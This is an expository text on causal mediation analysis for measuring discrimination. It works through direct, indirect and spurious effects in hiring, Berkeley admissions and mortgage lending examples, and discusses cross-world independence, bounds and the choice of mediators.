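We can apply the formulas from the previous section with department as the mediator. This assumes that sex and department are unconfounded. For example, nothing outside the table can affect both the choice of department and the admission decision. With men as the reference group, the natural direct effect is the average of the last column, weighted by the share of men who applied to each department. Department A has 31% of the weight and contributes 6.2 points. The other five departments bring the total to +7.1 points.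 If the departments had treated male applicants as they treated women, 51.6% of the men would have been admitted instead of 44.5%.

If we weight the same column by women's choices, department A counts for only 6%, so its contribution shrinks to 1.2 points. The small deficits in C and E cancel most of the remaining advantage, and the direct effect of being a woman is +0.1 points.

The natural indirect effect (NIE), which applies men's admission rates to women's choices, is −14.3 points, and in the reverse direction it is +21.3 points. Pearl's identity holds in both forms, since 7.1 − 21.3 and −14.3 + 0.1 both equal −14.2. Simply adding the natural direct effect (7.1) and the NIE (−14.3) gives −7.2, about half the real gap.

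A compromise is to weight each department by its total number of applicants, men and women together. Freedman, Pisani and Purves do this in a textbook calculation, which the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* reproduces. The average admission rates are 39% for men and 43% for women, a lead of about four points for women.

Women's estimated advantage is thus seven points, four points or none, depending on the population chosen, and each estimate is right for its population. For a complaint by the women who applied, the women's weights seem the natural choice, because the complaint concerns the departments where those women were competing. The 7.1-point estimate concerns men, and it is also less certain because it uses the results of 108 women in A and 25 in B to predict what would have happened to more than half of the men. Its standard error is roughly 2.5 points,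 mostly due to department B.

The University of Toronto handout includes a separate test for each department. Department A is the only one where the difference is too large to attribute to chance, and women's odds of admission there were almost three times men's. The handout also tests for an interaction between sex and department, and finds that a pattern this uneven would be very unlikely if sex changed the odds equally in every department. This test uses odds, not percentage points, but department A stands out on both scales.

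Even women's lead in A does not necessarily mean that the committee favoured them. If the few women who applied there were stronger candidates than the men, equal treatment would produce the same figures. And if the women's choices explain the gap, it is still an open question whether that explanation is fair.

### Pay-gap decompositions

Demographers and economists were choosing between these weights long before 2001. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the difference between two groups' rates into a part due to their composition and a part due to their rates within each category. She weighted by the average of the two groups, so neither served as the reference. For the hiring example, this gives −0.15 for treatment and −0.09 for qualifications, each halfway between the pure and total versions. For Berkeley it gives +3.6 and −17.8 points.

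The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a similar method for analysing pay gaps in 1973. The analyst fits one regression of pay on characteristics such as experience for men and another for women. In an invented example, everyone starts on $20,000, and each year of experience adds $1,000 to a man's pay but only $800 to a woman's. Men average ten years of experience and women eight, so men earn $30,000 on average and women $26,400.

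If we value experience at the men's rate, women's two missing years account for $2,000 of the $3,600 gap. Economists call this the explained part. The other $1,600 is the unexplained part, which arises because women earn $200 less for each of their eight years. If we value experience at the women's rate, the explained part is $1,600 and the unexplained part is $2,000. These two calculations correspond to the two rows of the earlier table. Using the men's rate gives the pure indirect and total direct effects, and using the women's rate gives the total indirect and pure direct effects.

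The resemblance is arithmetic, though, and the arithmetic works for any two groups, whatever causes the difference between them. The explained part is an indirect effect only if sex affects the characteristics in the regressions. Economists often include age or region, but sex does not affect when or where someone was born. A pay difference due to age then counts as explained, although age is not a mediator. A causal reading also requires that the regressions have the right form and that no omitted variable confounds the comparison. If poor health both interrupts careers and lowers pay, for instance, the regressions will overstate the effect of experience on pay, and both parts may be wrong. Without these conditions, an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition still usefully describes a pay gap, but its unexplained part does not measure direct discrimination.

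### Confounders and the observed gap

In the hiring example, men and women have so far differed only in ways that their sex brought about, so the total effect and the observed gap have been the same. To separate them, Zhang and Bareinboim sort the variables into four groups in a diagram called the standard fairness model:

- The protected attribute X can affect the mediators M and the decision Y.
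- The confounders C are associated with X, perhaps as its causes, and can affect M and Y.
- The mediators M can affect Y.

An analyst does not have to work out how the mediators affect one another, or how the confounders do. The model is compatible with any pattern of associations among the four groups of variables, so data on these variables can neither contradict nor confirm it. The model assumes that there are no unrecorded confounders, and the analyst has to defend that assumption on other grounds.

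Suppose the employer in the example recruits in two cities. Hiring rates in the first city are the ones used so far, and in the second every applicant's chance of being hired is 0.1 higher. For reasons that have nothing to do with their sex, 50% of the male applicants and 20% of the female applicants live in the second city. Within each sex, the share of applicants who are qualified is the same in both cities. The employer now hires 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.65 of the men and 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.38 of the women, so the observed gap is −0.27.

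Zhang and Bareinboim define three effects that together make up this gap. In the notation used here, where "| x1" means that we average over the applicants who really are women, they are:

spurious effect: SE(x0→x1) = E[Y(x0) | x1] − E[Y | x0]

indirect effect: IE(x0→x1 | x1) = E[Y(x0, M(x1)) | x1] − E[Y(x0) | x1]

direct effect: DE(x1→x0 | x1) = E[Y(x0, M(x1)) | x1] − E[Y | x1]

The spurious effect compares the men with the women as they would have fared had they been men. In lecture slides, Plečko and Bareinboim describe it as the difference that would remain between a man and a woman if both had been men. The other two are natural effects for women only. The direct effect again runs from woman to man, so it enters the formula with a minus sign:

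observed gap = SE(x0→x1) + IE(x0→x1 | x1) − DE(x1→x0 | x1).

We can follow the formula by starting with the male applicants and changing one thing at a time until we reach the female applicants:

| Cities as for | Qualifications as for | Treatment as for | Hiring rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| men | men | men | 0.65 | |
| women | men | men | 0.62 | −0.03 (spurious) |
| women | women | men | 0.52 | −0.10 (indirect) |
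| women | women | women | 0.38 | −0.14 (direct) |

The changes add up to −0.27. Zhang and Bareinboim also give a version based on the male applicants, in which the direct route contributes −0.16, the indirect route −0.08 and the confounder −0.03. The analyst still has to choose a reference group when a confounder is included.

An auditor who did not know about the two cities would attribute too much direct discrimination to the employer. Over both cities together, the employer hires 85% of qualified men and 62% of qualified women, and 35% of unqualified men and 22% of unqualified women. Weighted by the shares of men who are qualified and unqualified, these gaps give an apparent direct effect of 0.6 × (−0.23) + 0.4 × (−0.13) = −0.19, but the true direct effect is −0.16. An auditor who has recorded the city can find the direct and indirect effects by applying the earlier formulas within each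 city and averaging the results. To find the spurious effect, the auditor multiplies each city's hiring rate for men by the share of women who apply there minus the share of men who do, then adds the results, which gives 0.60 × (0.8 − 0.5) + 0.70 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.03.

A gap can also be entirely spurious. In a simulated lawsuit over religious discrimination, Zhang and Bareinboim imagine a company that hires only applicants with higher education, in a society where education makes people less religious. The company hires all of the non-believers and none of the believers, a gap of 100 percentage points. Yet the total effect of religion and both natural effects are about zero, because becoming a believer would not change anyone's education. An expert witness who calculated only those effects could not explain the gap.

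The spurious part of the gap can still do harm. Zhang and Bareinboim count it as a form of indirect discrimination and compare it to redlining, where banks refuse to serve certain districts whose residents are mostly of one race. In the hiring example, a woman might ask why living in the second city should improve anyone's chances. An analysis limited to the NDE and the NIE would not cover her complaint.

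Zhang and Bareinboim use their formula to predict what different reforms would achieve. In one simulation the observed gap is 35 points. Removing the direct route would leave 28 points, removing the indirect route would leave 31, and breaking the link through the confounder would leave 12. Each prediction comes from deleting the corresponding term from the formula, which can give the wrong answer when there is an interaction. In the two-city example, deleting the indirect term of −0.10 gives a predicted gap of 17 points if women had men's qualifications. The gap would in fact be 19 points, because an employer who still penalised women would reward those qualifications less. In the version based on male applicants, the indirect term is −0.08, and deleting it gives the correct gap.

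They also suggest a numerical reading of the requirement in American law that affirmative action be "narrowly tailored". If the employer in the two-city example stopped penalising women, qualifications and location would still leave a gap of 13 points. On their reading, the employer could then prefer women directly, but by no more than 13 points, because a stronger preference would put men behind.

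### Averages that hide opposite effects

Large effects can cancel out and leave no observed gap. In another of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the observed gap is about zero although the direct and indirect effects are each about 80 points in size. Splitting the gap by route reveals effects like these, but not effects that run along the same route and cancel because they affect different people in opposite directions.

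Plečko and Bareinboim give the example of a startup whose treatment of men and women depends on their age. Among younger applicants, a man is 20 points likelier to get a job than a woman with the same education. Among older applicants, the woman is 20 points likelier to get it. Half of all applicants are older, so the natural direct effect is

0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0,

even though the company takes sex into account in every decision it makes. If the natural direct effect is not zero, we can conclude that sex affects the decision directly, but if it is zero we cannot conclude the opposite. The +0.1 at Berkeley is also an average of this kind. It combines a 20-point lead for women in department A with deficits of three or four points in C and E, where many more women applied.

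Plečko and Bareinboim respond by calculating the direct effect for smaller and smaller groups. They call one measure more powerful than another if it can detect everything the other detects and sometimes more. The simplest refinement is to average over women only, as in Zhang and Bareinboim's formula. In the startup's model, about 59% of the women are in the younger group, so on average they are 3.6 percentage points less likely to get a job than if they had been men. The men tend to be older, so on average they are 3.6 points less likely to get a job than if they had been women.

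Averaging within levels of the confounder reveals still more. Among younger applicants alone, the direct effect of being a woman is the full −20 points. We can also condition on mediators. In a second version of the example, the startup penalises women by ten points unless they have at least 20 years of education, and the direct effect over all applicants is about −9 points. The company argues in court that it is mostly interested in highly educated people. Among applicants with more than 20 years of education, the effect is zero. Conditioning on education therefore supports the company's claim about this group, but it also shows that women with less education face the full penalty.

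The final step is to calculate the effect for each individual, which is in theory the most powerful measure. But smaller groups provide less data. Berkeley's department B had only 25 female applicants, and dividing them further by age or grades would leave very few in each group to average. For a single individual, the records contain only one of the two decisions that the effect compares.

Auditors therefore cannot detect some cancellations from the records. Suppose two managers share the applications at random, and one favours men as strongly as the other favours women. Men and women will then have equal success at every age and level of education. If the files do not record who read which application, every average effect of sex that an auditor could calculate from them will be zero. But a woman whose application went to the first manager may still have lost the job because of her sex,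 and her claim would meet the test in the Carson ruling.

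## What must be assumed to estimate the effects from data

The earlier calculation of the natural direct effect put the unobserved hiring rate E[Y(x1, M(x0))] at 0.44, assuming no confounding. "No confounding" stands for several separate assumptions. Experiments could in principle check most of them, but not the one that relates the qualifications a person would have as a man to how the same person would be treated as a woman.

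### The mediation formula

Consider applicants who share the same values c of the recorded confounders C, such as age and city. We can divide them by the qualifications m that they would have as men, and average over the divisions:

E[Y(x1, M(x0)) | c] = Σ_m E[Y(x1, m) | M(x0) = m, c] × P(M(x0) = m | c).

So far this is only arithmetic. The difficulty is in the first factor. When m is "qualified", it is the rate at which the employer would hire, as qualified women, those applicants who would have been qualified as men. Nobody can pick these applicants out from among the firm's women. The derivation gets past this point by assuming that, as qualified women, they would fare no differently from other applicants with the same c:

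E[Y(x1, m) | M(x0) = m, c] = E[Y(x1, m) | c].

Cross-world independence is the assumption that, given the covariates, the decision under one value of the trait is independent of the mediator under the other value.

Two quantities remain, and each involves only one sex. The first, E[Y(x1, m) | c], is the hiring rate if all these applicants were women with qualifications m. We replace it with the rate among actual women who have those qualifications:

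E[Y(x1, m) | c] = E[Y(x1, m) | x1, c] = E[Y(x1, m) | x1, m, c] = E(Y | x1, m, c).

The first equality requires that nothing unrecorded confounds sex and hiring, and the second that nothing unrecorded confounds qualifications and hiring. The third, which statisticians call consistency, requires that the recorded decision for a woman who has qualifications m is the one the model gives for a woman with those qualifications.

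The other quantity is the share of applicants who would have qualifications m as men. If nothing unrecorded confounds sex and qualifications, this is the share among actual men, P(m | x0, c). Averaging over the confounders gives the mediation formula:

E[Y(x1, M(x0))] = Σ_c Σ_m E(Y | x1, m, c) P(m | x0, c) P(c).

The formula combines women's hiring rates with men's qualifications. Swapping x0 and x1 gives the rate used to calculate the natural indirect effect. For the firm that recruits in two cities, C is the city, and the formula amounts to the within-city calculation in the previous section.

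Pearl proved a more general version in 2001, in which different covariates can be used to control confounding of different links. For example, adjusting for city might be enough to compare men's and women's qualifications fairly, while a fair comparison of their hiring rates also requires adjusting for age.

With two cities and two levels of qualification, an auditor can find every term by counting. With dozens of covariates, most combinations match nobody in the records, so analysts fit three statistical models, for hiring, qualifications, and the probability that an applicant with given covariates is a woman. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, describe "triply robust" estimators, which give the right answer if any two of these models are right. The "doubly robust" estimators used for ordinary causal effects need only one correct model out of two. Both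 kinds can still give wrong answers if a causal assumption is false.

### The ordinary assumptions in hiring

Although sex at birth is close to random, people choose whether to apply for a job, so unrecorded differences between male and female applicants can confound the relationship between sex and hiring. If a firm has a reputation for rejecting women, perhaps only the most determined women apply, and their determination may help them at interview. An auditor with no record of their determination would then underestimate the penalty against women.

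The way a firm recruits can confound sex and qualifications. Suppose it advertises to men across the country but finds most of its female applicants in one town with poor schools. The women will have fewer qualifications because of where the firm found them, but the mediation formula would count the difference as an indirect effect of sex.

In the hiring example, estimates can be wrong if something helps people to qualify and also helps them get the job in some other way. Family wealth did this in the first section and hid a ten-point penalty against female graduates. Talent could do the same, since interviewers notice talent that no file records. Assigning the trait at random would not solve this problem. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025) stress in *Bounds for causal mediation effects* that the assumptions can fail even in a randomised trial, because the experimenter randomises the treatment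 (here, the trait) but not the mediator (qualifications).

The formula also requires overlap between the groups. It applies women's hiring rates to men's qualifications, so every qualification that men have must also occur among women with the same covariates. If some male applicants served in a regiment that did not admit women, the records contain no evidence of how the employer would treat a woman with that service. Adding covariates makes hidden confounding less likely, but it also makes overlap less likely, because it divides the applicants into smaller subgroups, more of which will contain no women, or no men, at some level of qualification.

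### Cross-world independence

Cross-world independence rules out cases like the following. Suppose half of all applicants have a forceful temperament, and would have it as either sex. Teachers encourage forceful boys, so 80% of forceful applicants would be qualified if they were men, compared with 40% of the others. Teachers ignore forcefulness in girls, so 40% of both groups would be qualified if they were women. The employer does not care about forcefulness in men but dislikes it in women. It hires 40% of qualified women who are forceful and 80% of those who are not. It hires 20% of unqualified women, whether or not they are forceful.

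These figures reproduce the table of the running example exactly. Overall, 60% of men and 40% of women are qualified, and the employer hires 60% of qualified women and 20% of unqualified ones. The mediation formula again gives 0.44, and a natural direct effect of −0.16. But the true rate is different:

- forceful applicants: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36
- other applicants: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

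The average is 0.40, so the natural direct effect is −0.20. If the employer had the opposite preference and hired 80% of forceful qualified women and 40% of the rest, the true effect would be −0.12, but the formula would still give −0.16.

Among men, temperament affects qualifications but not hiring, and among women it affects hiring but not qualifications, so there is no ordinary confounding. Temperament causes an error only when we combine a man's qualifications with a woman's treatment. An auditor who recorded temperament could get the right answer by including it in C, but one who did not would see no sign of the error in the data.

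An experiment would not reveal the problem either. An experimenter who could assign sex at birth and follow people's whole lives would see what qualifications some people acquired as men and how employers treated others as women, but would never see both for the same person. Assigning qualifications as well would expose any ordinary confounding of qualifications and hiring, but it still would not show which of the women would have been qualified as men. Cinelli and colleagues write that randomisation cannot enforce the assumption and that no evidence can falsify it.

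Whether an analyst must state the cross-world independence assumption depends on the causal model. In Pearl's models, the unobserved terms U_M and U_Y are independent once the diagram includes every common cause. The qualifications an applicant would have as a man are f_M(x0, U_M), and the decision the applicant would get as a woman is f_Y(x1, m, U_Y). If the two U terms are independent, so are these qualifications and this decision, whichever sex we put into each function, and cross-world independence follows from the model.

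The epidemiologist James Robins proposed a weaker model in 1986, in which independence is required only among variables that could occur together in a single world, such as a person's qualifications as a woman and her treatment as a woman. The example of the forceful applicants satisfies Robins's requirement but not Pearl's. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe Pearl's model as a strict submodel of the single-world one, meaning that it has all the same assumptions and some more. The same diagram can represent either model, so an analyst who draws the three arrows of the hiring diagram and interprets them with Pearl's model has made the cross-world assumption without writing it down.

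Pearl argues in defence that people can meaningfully judge assumptions about counterfactuals only when these are stated in structural form. An employment lawyer would have no idea whether Y(x1, m) is independent of M(x0), but might well think of temperament if asked whether anything unrecorded affects both education and hiring. Critics such as Robins object to estimates that rest on a claim no experiment could refute. Both positions seem reasonable, and they conflict less than they appear to, because a diagram can help an analyst look for variables like temperament but cannot show that none has been missed.

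### When sex affects a common cause of qualifications and hiring

The assumption fails even in Pearl's models in one common situation, when sex affects something that in turn affects both qualifications and hiring. Career breaks are an example if women take them more often than men, if they make people less likely to complete a professional qualification, and if the employer also dislikes gaps in a CV.

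Breaks confound qualifications and hiring if the auditor leaves them out of C, but Pearl's theorem does not allow C to include them, because they are effects of the trait. In the nested counterfactual, the break that the applicant would have taken as a man shapes the qualifications, and the break that the applicant would have taken as a woman shapes the employer's reaction. The two breaks are related, since a person with a serious illness might take one as either sex. The applicant's qualifications as a man therefore carry information about the gap in the applicant's CV as a woman, but the records never contain both breaks for the same person.

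Breum and colleagues think this limits the practical use of natural effects. The limitation is severe in studies of discrimination, because sex and race come before almost everything else in a person's life, so few common causes of qualifications and hiring are certain to be unaffected by them.

One option is to treat breaks and qualifications together as the mediator. The direct effect then becomes the part that bypasses both, which differs from the original direct effect, and separating the two indirect routes takes further assumptions. Chen and Lin (2025) offer another option in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*. If the penalty against women is on average the same at every level of qualification, whatever qualifications the applicants would have had as men, then the natural direct effect equals the controlled direct effect. An auditor who has recorded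 the breaks can estimate the controlled direct effect and subtract it from the total effect to get the indirect effect. The running example does not meet this condition, because its penalty is 0.2 at one level and 0.1 at the other. An experiment could not confirm the condition either, because it also refers to qualifications in a counterfactual world.

### What the data allow without it

An auditor who does not assume cross-world independence can still find the range of effects compatible with the data. In the running example, the employer would hire 60% of all applicants if they were qualified women, and 60% of all applicants would be qualified if they were men. These two groups overlap in at least 20% and at most 60% of applicants. The employer would hire 20% of applicants if they were unqualified women, and 40% would be unqualified if they were men. These two groups overlap in between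 0% and 20% of applicants. Adding the two overlaps gives a value of E[Y(x1, M(x0))] between 0.2 and 0.8. Subtracting men's hiring rate of 0.60 gives a natural direct effect between −0.40 and +0.20.

So the same records that gave −0.16 under the full set of assumptions are compatible with either a penalty under which men would lose two thirds of their jobs or a preference for women. Breum and colleagues show that this calculation, which uses inequalities Maurice Fréchet published in 1935, gives the same bounds that Robins and Richardson had derived by another method.

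Some of the possibilities inside the bounds are far-fetched. For the rate to reach 0.8, the employer would have to reject a fifth of all applicants, as women, if they were qualified and hire them if they were not. If we assume that being qualified never prevents anyone from getting the job, the upper limit on the direct effect falls to zero. We might also assume that being a woman never gives anyone a qualification that they would have lacked as a man. As women, 20% of applicants would then get the job regardless and 40% only if qualified. Of the 40% of applicants who would be qualified as either sex, two fifths, or 16% of all applicants, need the qualification to get the job as women. Another 20% of applicants would be qualified only as men, and anywhere from none to all of them might need it. The rate is therefore between 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36 and 0.56, and the direct effect is certainly negative.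 Nabi and Benkeser note that such assumptions can narrow the bounds where an analyst can justify them.

If we also drop the assumption that nothing unrecorded confounds qualifications and hiring, the records no longer constrain the missing rate, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

| What the auditor assumes | Natural direct effect |
|---|---|
| Everything in the mediation formula | −0.16 |
| No cross-world independence, but qualifications never hurt and being a woman never helps anyone to qualify | −0.24 to −0.04 |
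| No cross-world independence, but qualifications never hurt | −0.40 to 0 |
| No cross-world independence | −0.40 to +0.20 |
| No cross-world independence, and possible confounding of qualifications and hiring | −0.60 to +0.40 |

Breum and colleagues found a similar pattern in a trial where infants at high risk of peanut allergy either ate or avoided peanuts. Among the 530 infants they analysed, the allergy developed in 13.7% of those who avoided peanuts and 1.9% of those who ate them. The estimated direct effect, bypassing a measure of immune response, was 6.6 percentage points. Without assuming cross-world independence, the effect could lie anywhere from just below zero to roughly 25 points. Allowing for confounding of immune response and allergy widens the range to between −32 and +41 points. The researchers suggest publishing the estimate and both ranges together. With a single mediator,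 the range that allows for confounding is always at least as wide as the other, and they consider such confounding likely in the peanut trial. For an auditor, hidden causes of both qualifications and hiring may therefore be a more pressing worry than cross-world independence, which has attracted most of the controversy.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, calculate ranges for the effects when the causal diagram may contain hidden common causes. Their program first uses associations in the data to find the possible diagrams, and the analyst discards those that conflict with background knowledge. The program then generates thousands of complete causal models that fit the diagram and the data, calculates the effect in each, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

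They tested the program on COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. For one version of the direct effect of being over 30 on the chance of a high score, the range was −23.5 to +0.1 percentage points. Unlike the bounds in the table, these ranges are not strict. When two models fit the data equally well, each model's share of the sample depends on the program's starting assumptions, so a 95% range can leave out values consistent with the data.

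The results for race depend even more on the diagram. African-American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score, yet the reported direct and indirect effects of race were exactly zero. This is because the diagram Rho and colleagues chose had no path from race to the score, so the whole gap had to count as spurious. A different diagram would allow an indirect effect, for instance one where race affects a defendant's number of previous convictions through policing.

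### Drawing qualifications at random

Many statisticians avoid the cross-world assumption by estimating something else. An interventional effect does not give each applicant the qualifications that this applicant would have had as a man. It gives each one a random draw from the qualifications of men with the same covariates. If G(x0) is such a draw, the interventional direct effect is

E[Y(x1, G(x0))] − E[Y(x0, G(x0))].

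The mediation formula gives the right value for this quantity without cross-world independence, because a random draw is unrelated to the applicant's temperament or anything else about them beyond C. In the example of the forceful applicants, the interventional direct effect really is −0.16. The other assumptions are still needed, including no hidden confounding between qualifications and hiring.

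An interventional effect may serve as well as a natural effect for a policy maker who wants to change only the distribution of qualifications. It is less suitable for the court in the Carson case, because the judges' test keeps the plaintiff's own qualifications, while an interventional effect replaces them with another person's. Nabi and Benkeser add that an interventional effect need not represent any mechanism through which the treatment works, and that hardly anyone would carry out the random assignment it describes.

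Chen and Lin describe a more basic objection to interventional indirect effects, which the statistician Caleb Miles raised in 2023. An indirect effect should be zero if sex affects nobody's job prospects through qualifications. This is the case if, for every applicant, either sex makes no difference to their qualifications or their qualifications make no difference to the decision. The natural indirect effect is then always zero, but the interventional one can be nonzero.

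Suppose a firm hires every man who applies. Half of all applicants have family connections, and the firm would hire them even if they were women, qualified or not. All of these applicants would be qualified if they were men, but only half would be if they were women. If the remaining applicants were women, the firm would hire only the qualified ones. Half of this group would be qualified, the same half whether they were men or women.

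In this example, nobody loses a job because being a woman left them without a qualification. Connected applicants do not need qualifications, and unconnected applicants would have the same qualifications whether they were men or women. But 75% of men are qualified, compared with 50% of women. If we assign women qualifications drawn at random from the men's distribution, 75% of the unconnected women get the job, compared with 50% if we draw from the women's distribution. Since half of all applicants are unconnected, the interventional indirect effect, calculated under the firm's treatment of women, is −12.5 percentage points. The firm's records would not reveal this discrepancy, because connections and qualifications are unrelated among its women, and neither affects whether it hires a man.

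Miles proposed that the interventional effect passes the test if the trait and the mediator do not interact on average. Chen and Lin accept this for the simple diagram but give a counterexample for cases like the career-break example, where the trait affects a common cause of the mediator and the decision.

### Splitting the trait into components

With separable effects, each applicant keeps their own qualifications, and the trait is divided into two components instead, as smoking was in the example of the nicotine-free cigarette. In hiring, one component might be the sex that the employer perceives, and the other the sex that shaped the applicant's education. Dividing a person's sex in this way raises its own difficulties. The separable direct effect is the effect of changing only the first component, and the separable indirect effect is the effect of changing only the second.

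This approach is attractive because an experimenter could produce all four combinations of sex and name by sending out real applications from men and women under both men's and women's names. Breum and colleagues point out that such a four-arm trial could also check the assumptions behind estimates from ordinary records.

This approach works only if the components are really separate. The name must affect only the employer's treatment, and the applicant's upbringing must affect the decision only through the recorded qualifications. A mention of a girls' school would break the second condition. An experiment with written applications also leaves out the interview, where the employer in the earlier example encountered forceful women. If sex affects career breaks, the analyst has to decide which component causes them, and each choice defines a different direct effect.

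Chen and Lin argue that separable effects avoid the cross-world problem less fully than their supporters hope. If the components are separate for every individual, the separable effects equal the natural ones. But a trial can show only that the components are separate on average, and in that case the separable indirect effect can fail Miles's test too. They conclude that the natural indirect effect is the most fundamental of the three measures, though it requires assumptions that nobody can test. When hidden causes may affect both mediator and outcome, the bounds for separable and natural effects are identical, so Breum and colleagues advise choosing whichever effect answers the question at hand.

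Nabi and Benkeser instead look for conditions under which the natural effects themselves involve only one world. They use a "susceptibility marker", a characteristic that people have before treatment and that determines what their mediator would be under the reference value. In a vaccine trial, people with the marker would be those who would catch the disease if unvaccinated. With such a marker, the natural direct effect is an average of two controlled direct effects, one for people with the marker and one for people without it.

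In hiring, the marker would be an early characteristic that guaranteed a qualification to anyone who grew up as a man, and that both men and women needed in order to qualify. If auditors could observe it, they could test these claims, since a single unqualified man with the marker would refute them. It is hard to think of a characteristic that determines anyone's education so completely. Nabi and Benkeser claim only that their conditions show what a believer in natural effects would have to find, not that the conditions are plausible in most settings.

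### An estimate from New York mortgages

Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, applied interventional effects to mortgage lending. The data, which US lenders reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, cover 89,465 applications in New York State in 2022, with 82,721 from white applicants and 6,744 from Black applicants. Lenders denied 9.5% of the white applicants and 17.0% of the Black applicants. The mediators are income, credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio.

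Using a random subsample of 30,000 applications, Rajamanickam estimated that the total effect of race on denial was 7.9 percentage points. The indirect effect was 6.1 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.0), and the direct effect was 1.9 points (0.1 to 3.6). Rajamanickam presents the direct effect as a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination, and argues that the method works even when unmeasured factors, such as inherited wealth, affect both applicants' finances and lenders' decisions.

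The proof does not support this tolerance. One step replaces the average of Y(a, m), the denial rate if everyone of race a had finances m, with the denial rate among those who actually have finances m. The paper justifies this step by consistency and overlap, but it is the same step as the second equality in the derivation of E(Y | x1, m, c) above, which is valid only if nothing unmeasured affects both finances and denials. Suppose that half of applicants have family wealth, and that a lender denies 5% of applicants with family wealth and 25% of those without it, whatever their debts. If everyone had low debts, the lender would deny 15%. But if 80% of the people with low debts have family wealth, the lender denies only 9% of people with low debts. Chen and Lin, like Nabi and Benkeser, list the absence of such unmeasured causes among the requirements for interventional effects.

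The claim of a lower bound is also false. Rajamanickam argues that the natural direct effect must be at least as large as the interventional one if financial distress never makes a denial less likely. The example of the forceful applicants can meet the corresponding condition, that a qualification never prevents anyone from getting the job. Yet when the employer prefers forceful women, the natural penalty is 12 points, which is smaller than the interventional penalty of 16.

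The data also lack credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from the interest rate for approved loans and from the lender's stated reason for denial for the rest. Inferring scores from denial reasons uses the decision to construct one of its own supposed causes. This will tend to make poor credit look like a better explanation of denials than it is, which could move part of the gap from the direct to the indirect effect. Inferring scores from interest rates would do the same if lenders charged Black borrowers more than white borrowers with equal credit, because the higher rates would produce lower inferred scores. Errors that depend on the decision can distort the estimate in either direction, but the paper treats them as random noise that weakens the indirect effect.

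The analysis also adjusts for the income and racial composition of the applicant's neighbourhood, which assumes that race does not influence where people live. The Black applicants lived in areas where the minority share of the population was 30 percentage points higher on average. If race affects where people live, and where they live affects both their finances and lending decisions, then neighbourhood plays the same role here as career breaks do in hiring. Rajamanickam acknowledges that some of these variables may be mediators and expects that treating them as mediators would shrink the direct effect.

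The 1.9 points are best read as the unexplained part of an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which is the difference in denial rates that remains after adjustment for neighbourhood, recorded finances and imputed credit scores. Even this difference is fragile, because by the paper's calculation an unmeasured factor could account for all of it if the factor were associated with race and denial by a risk ratio of 1.68 each. An applicant's savings or real credit score might easily be such a factor.

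## Why the direct effect depends on which mediators are recorded

A lender that never looked at race could still have produced the 1.9-point direct effect in the New York mortgage data. If race affects how much people have saved, and the lender checked savings, then race affected denials through savings, which the data don't include. An analyst who had recorded savings would call this route indirect, but without that record it counts as part of the direct effect, because "direct" means only "not through the mediators in this model". The natural direct effect therefore depends on the analyst's list of mediators as well as on the lender's decisions.

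### A missing mediator

Suppose an employer ignores sex and gives every applicant a 0.2 chance of a job, plus 0.4 if qualified and 0.3 if experienced. Among male applicants, 60% are qualified and 70% are experienced, compared with 40% and 30% of female applicants. Within each sex, experience is unrelated to qualifications. The employer hires 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 65% of the men and 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 45% of the women.

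An auditor whose records leave out experience will find that the employer hires 81% of qualified men and 69% of qualified women, and 41% of unqualified men and 29% of unqualified women. The rate for women is 12 points lower in both the qualified and unqualified groups, so the natural direct effect is −0.12. If the records include experience, the auditor will find that the employer is equally likely to hire men and women with the same qualification and experience, so the natural direct effect is zero.

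| Mediators in the model | Natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Qualifications and experience | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Both rows are correct. When qualifications are the only recorded mediator, the natural direct effect is defined by holding them at their values for men and letting everything else, including experience, respond to sex. But a policy maker who mistook −0.12 for a measure of how the employer treats women would expect blind hiring to close 12 points of the gap, when it would close none.

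The estimate here correctly measures the effect of sex on hiring that does not pass through qualifications, because experience and qualifications are unrelated within each sex. If experience also helped people to qualify and was left out, it would confound the relationship between qualifications and hiring, as career breaks did in the previous section.

A missing mediator can also hide discrimination. Suppose the employer takes 0.12 off every woman's chance, but now 70% of the women and 30% of the men are experienced. Experience adds 0.3 to a person's chance, so the gap in experience raises women's average chance by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which cancels the penalty. The natural direct effect is then zero if experience is not recorded and −0.12 if it is. An auditor therefore needs to know how the missing mediator differs between the sexes before treating an estimate from incomplete records as an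 upper or lower limit on the employer's own bias.

An auditor who records more mediators can miss direct discrimination. Suppose a model includes the employer's belief about the applicant's sex as a mediator. Even an employer who openly refuses to hire women acts on that belief, so all the influence of sex runs through a recorded mediator and the direct effect is zero. Nobody would choose this model to look for discrimination, but less obvious versions of the same mistake are easy to make.

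### Mediators that the decision-maker produced

Suppose a firm's interviewers score applicants out of ten, and the firm hires everyone who scores at least seven. The interviewers take one point off every woman's score. If all the applicants were men, 50% would score at least seven and 20% would score exactly seven. The firm therefore hires 50% of men and 30% of women.

Men and women with the same score always get the same result, so if the auditor uses the score as the mediator, the natural direct effect is zero and the whole 20-point penalty is indirect. Yet the firm's staff marked women down for being women, which is direct discrimination under every legal definition in the first section.

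Using the interview score as the mediator is a problem because the score is part of the firm's decision. Suppose the auditor asks independent assessors to score the interview transcripts without knowing anyone's sex, and they give each applicant the score the firm would have given a man with the same transcript. With the assessors' score as the mediator, the direct effect is −0.20 and the indirect effect is zero.

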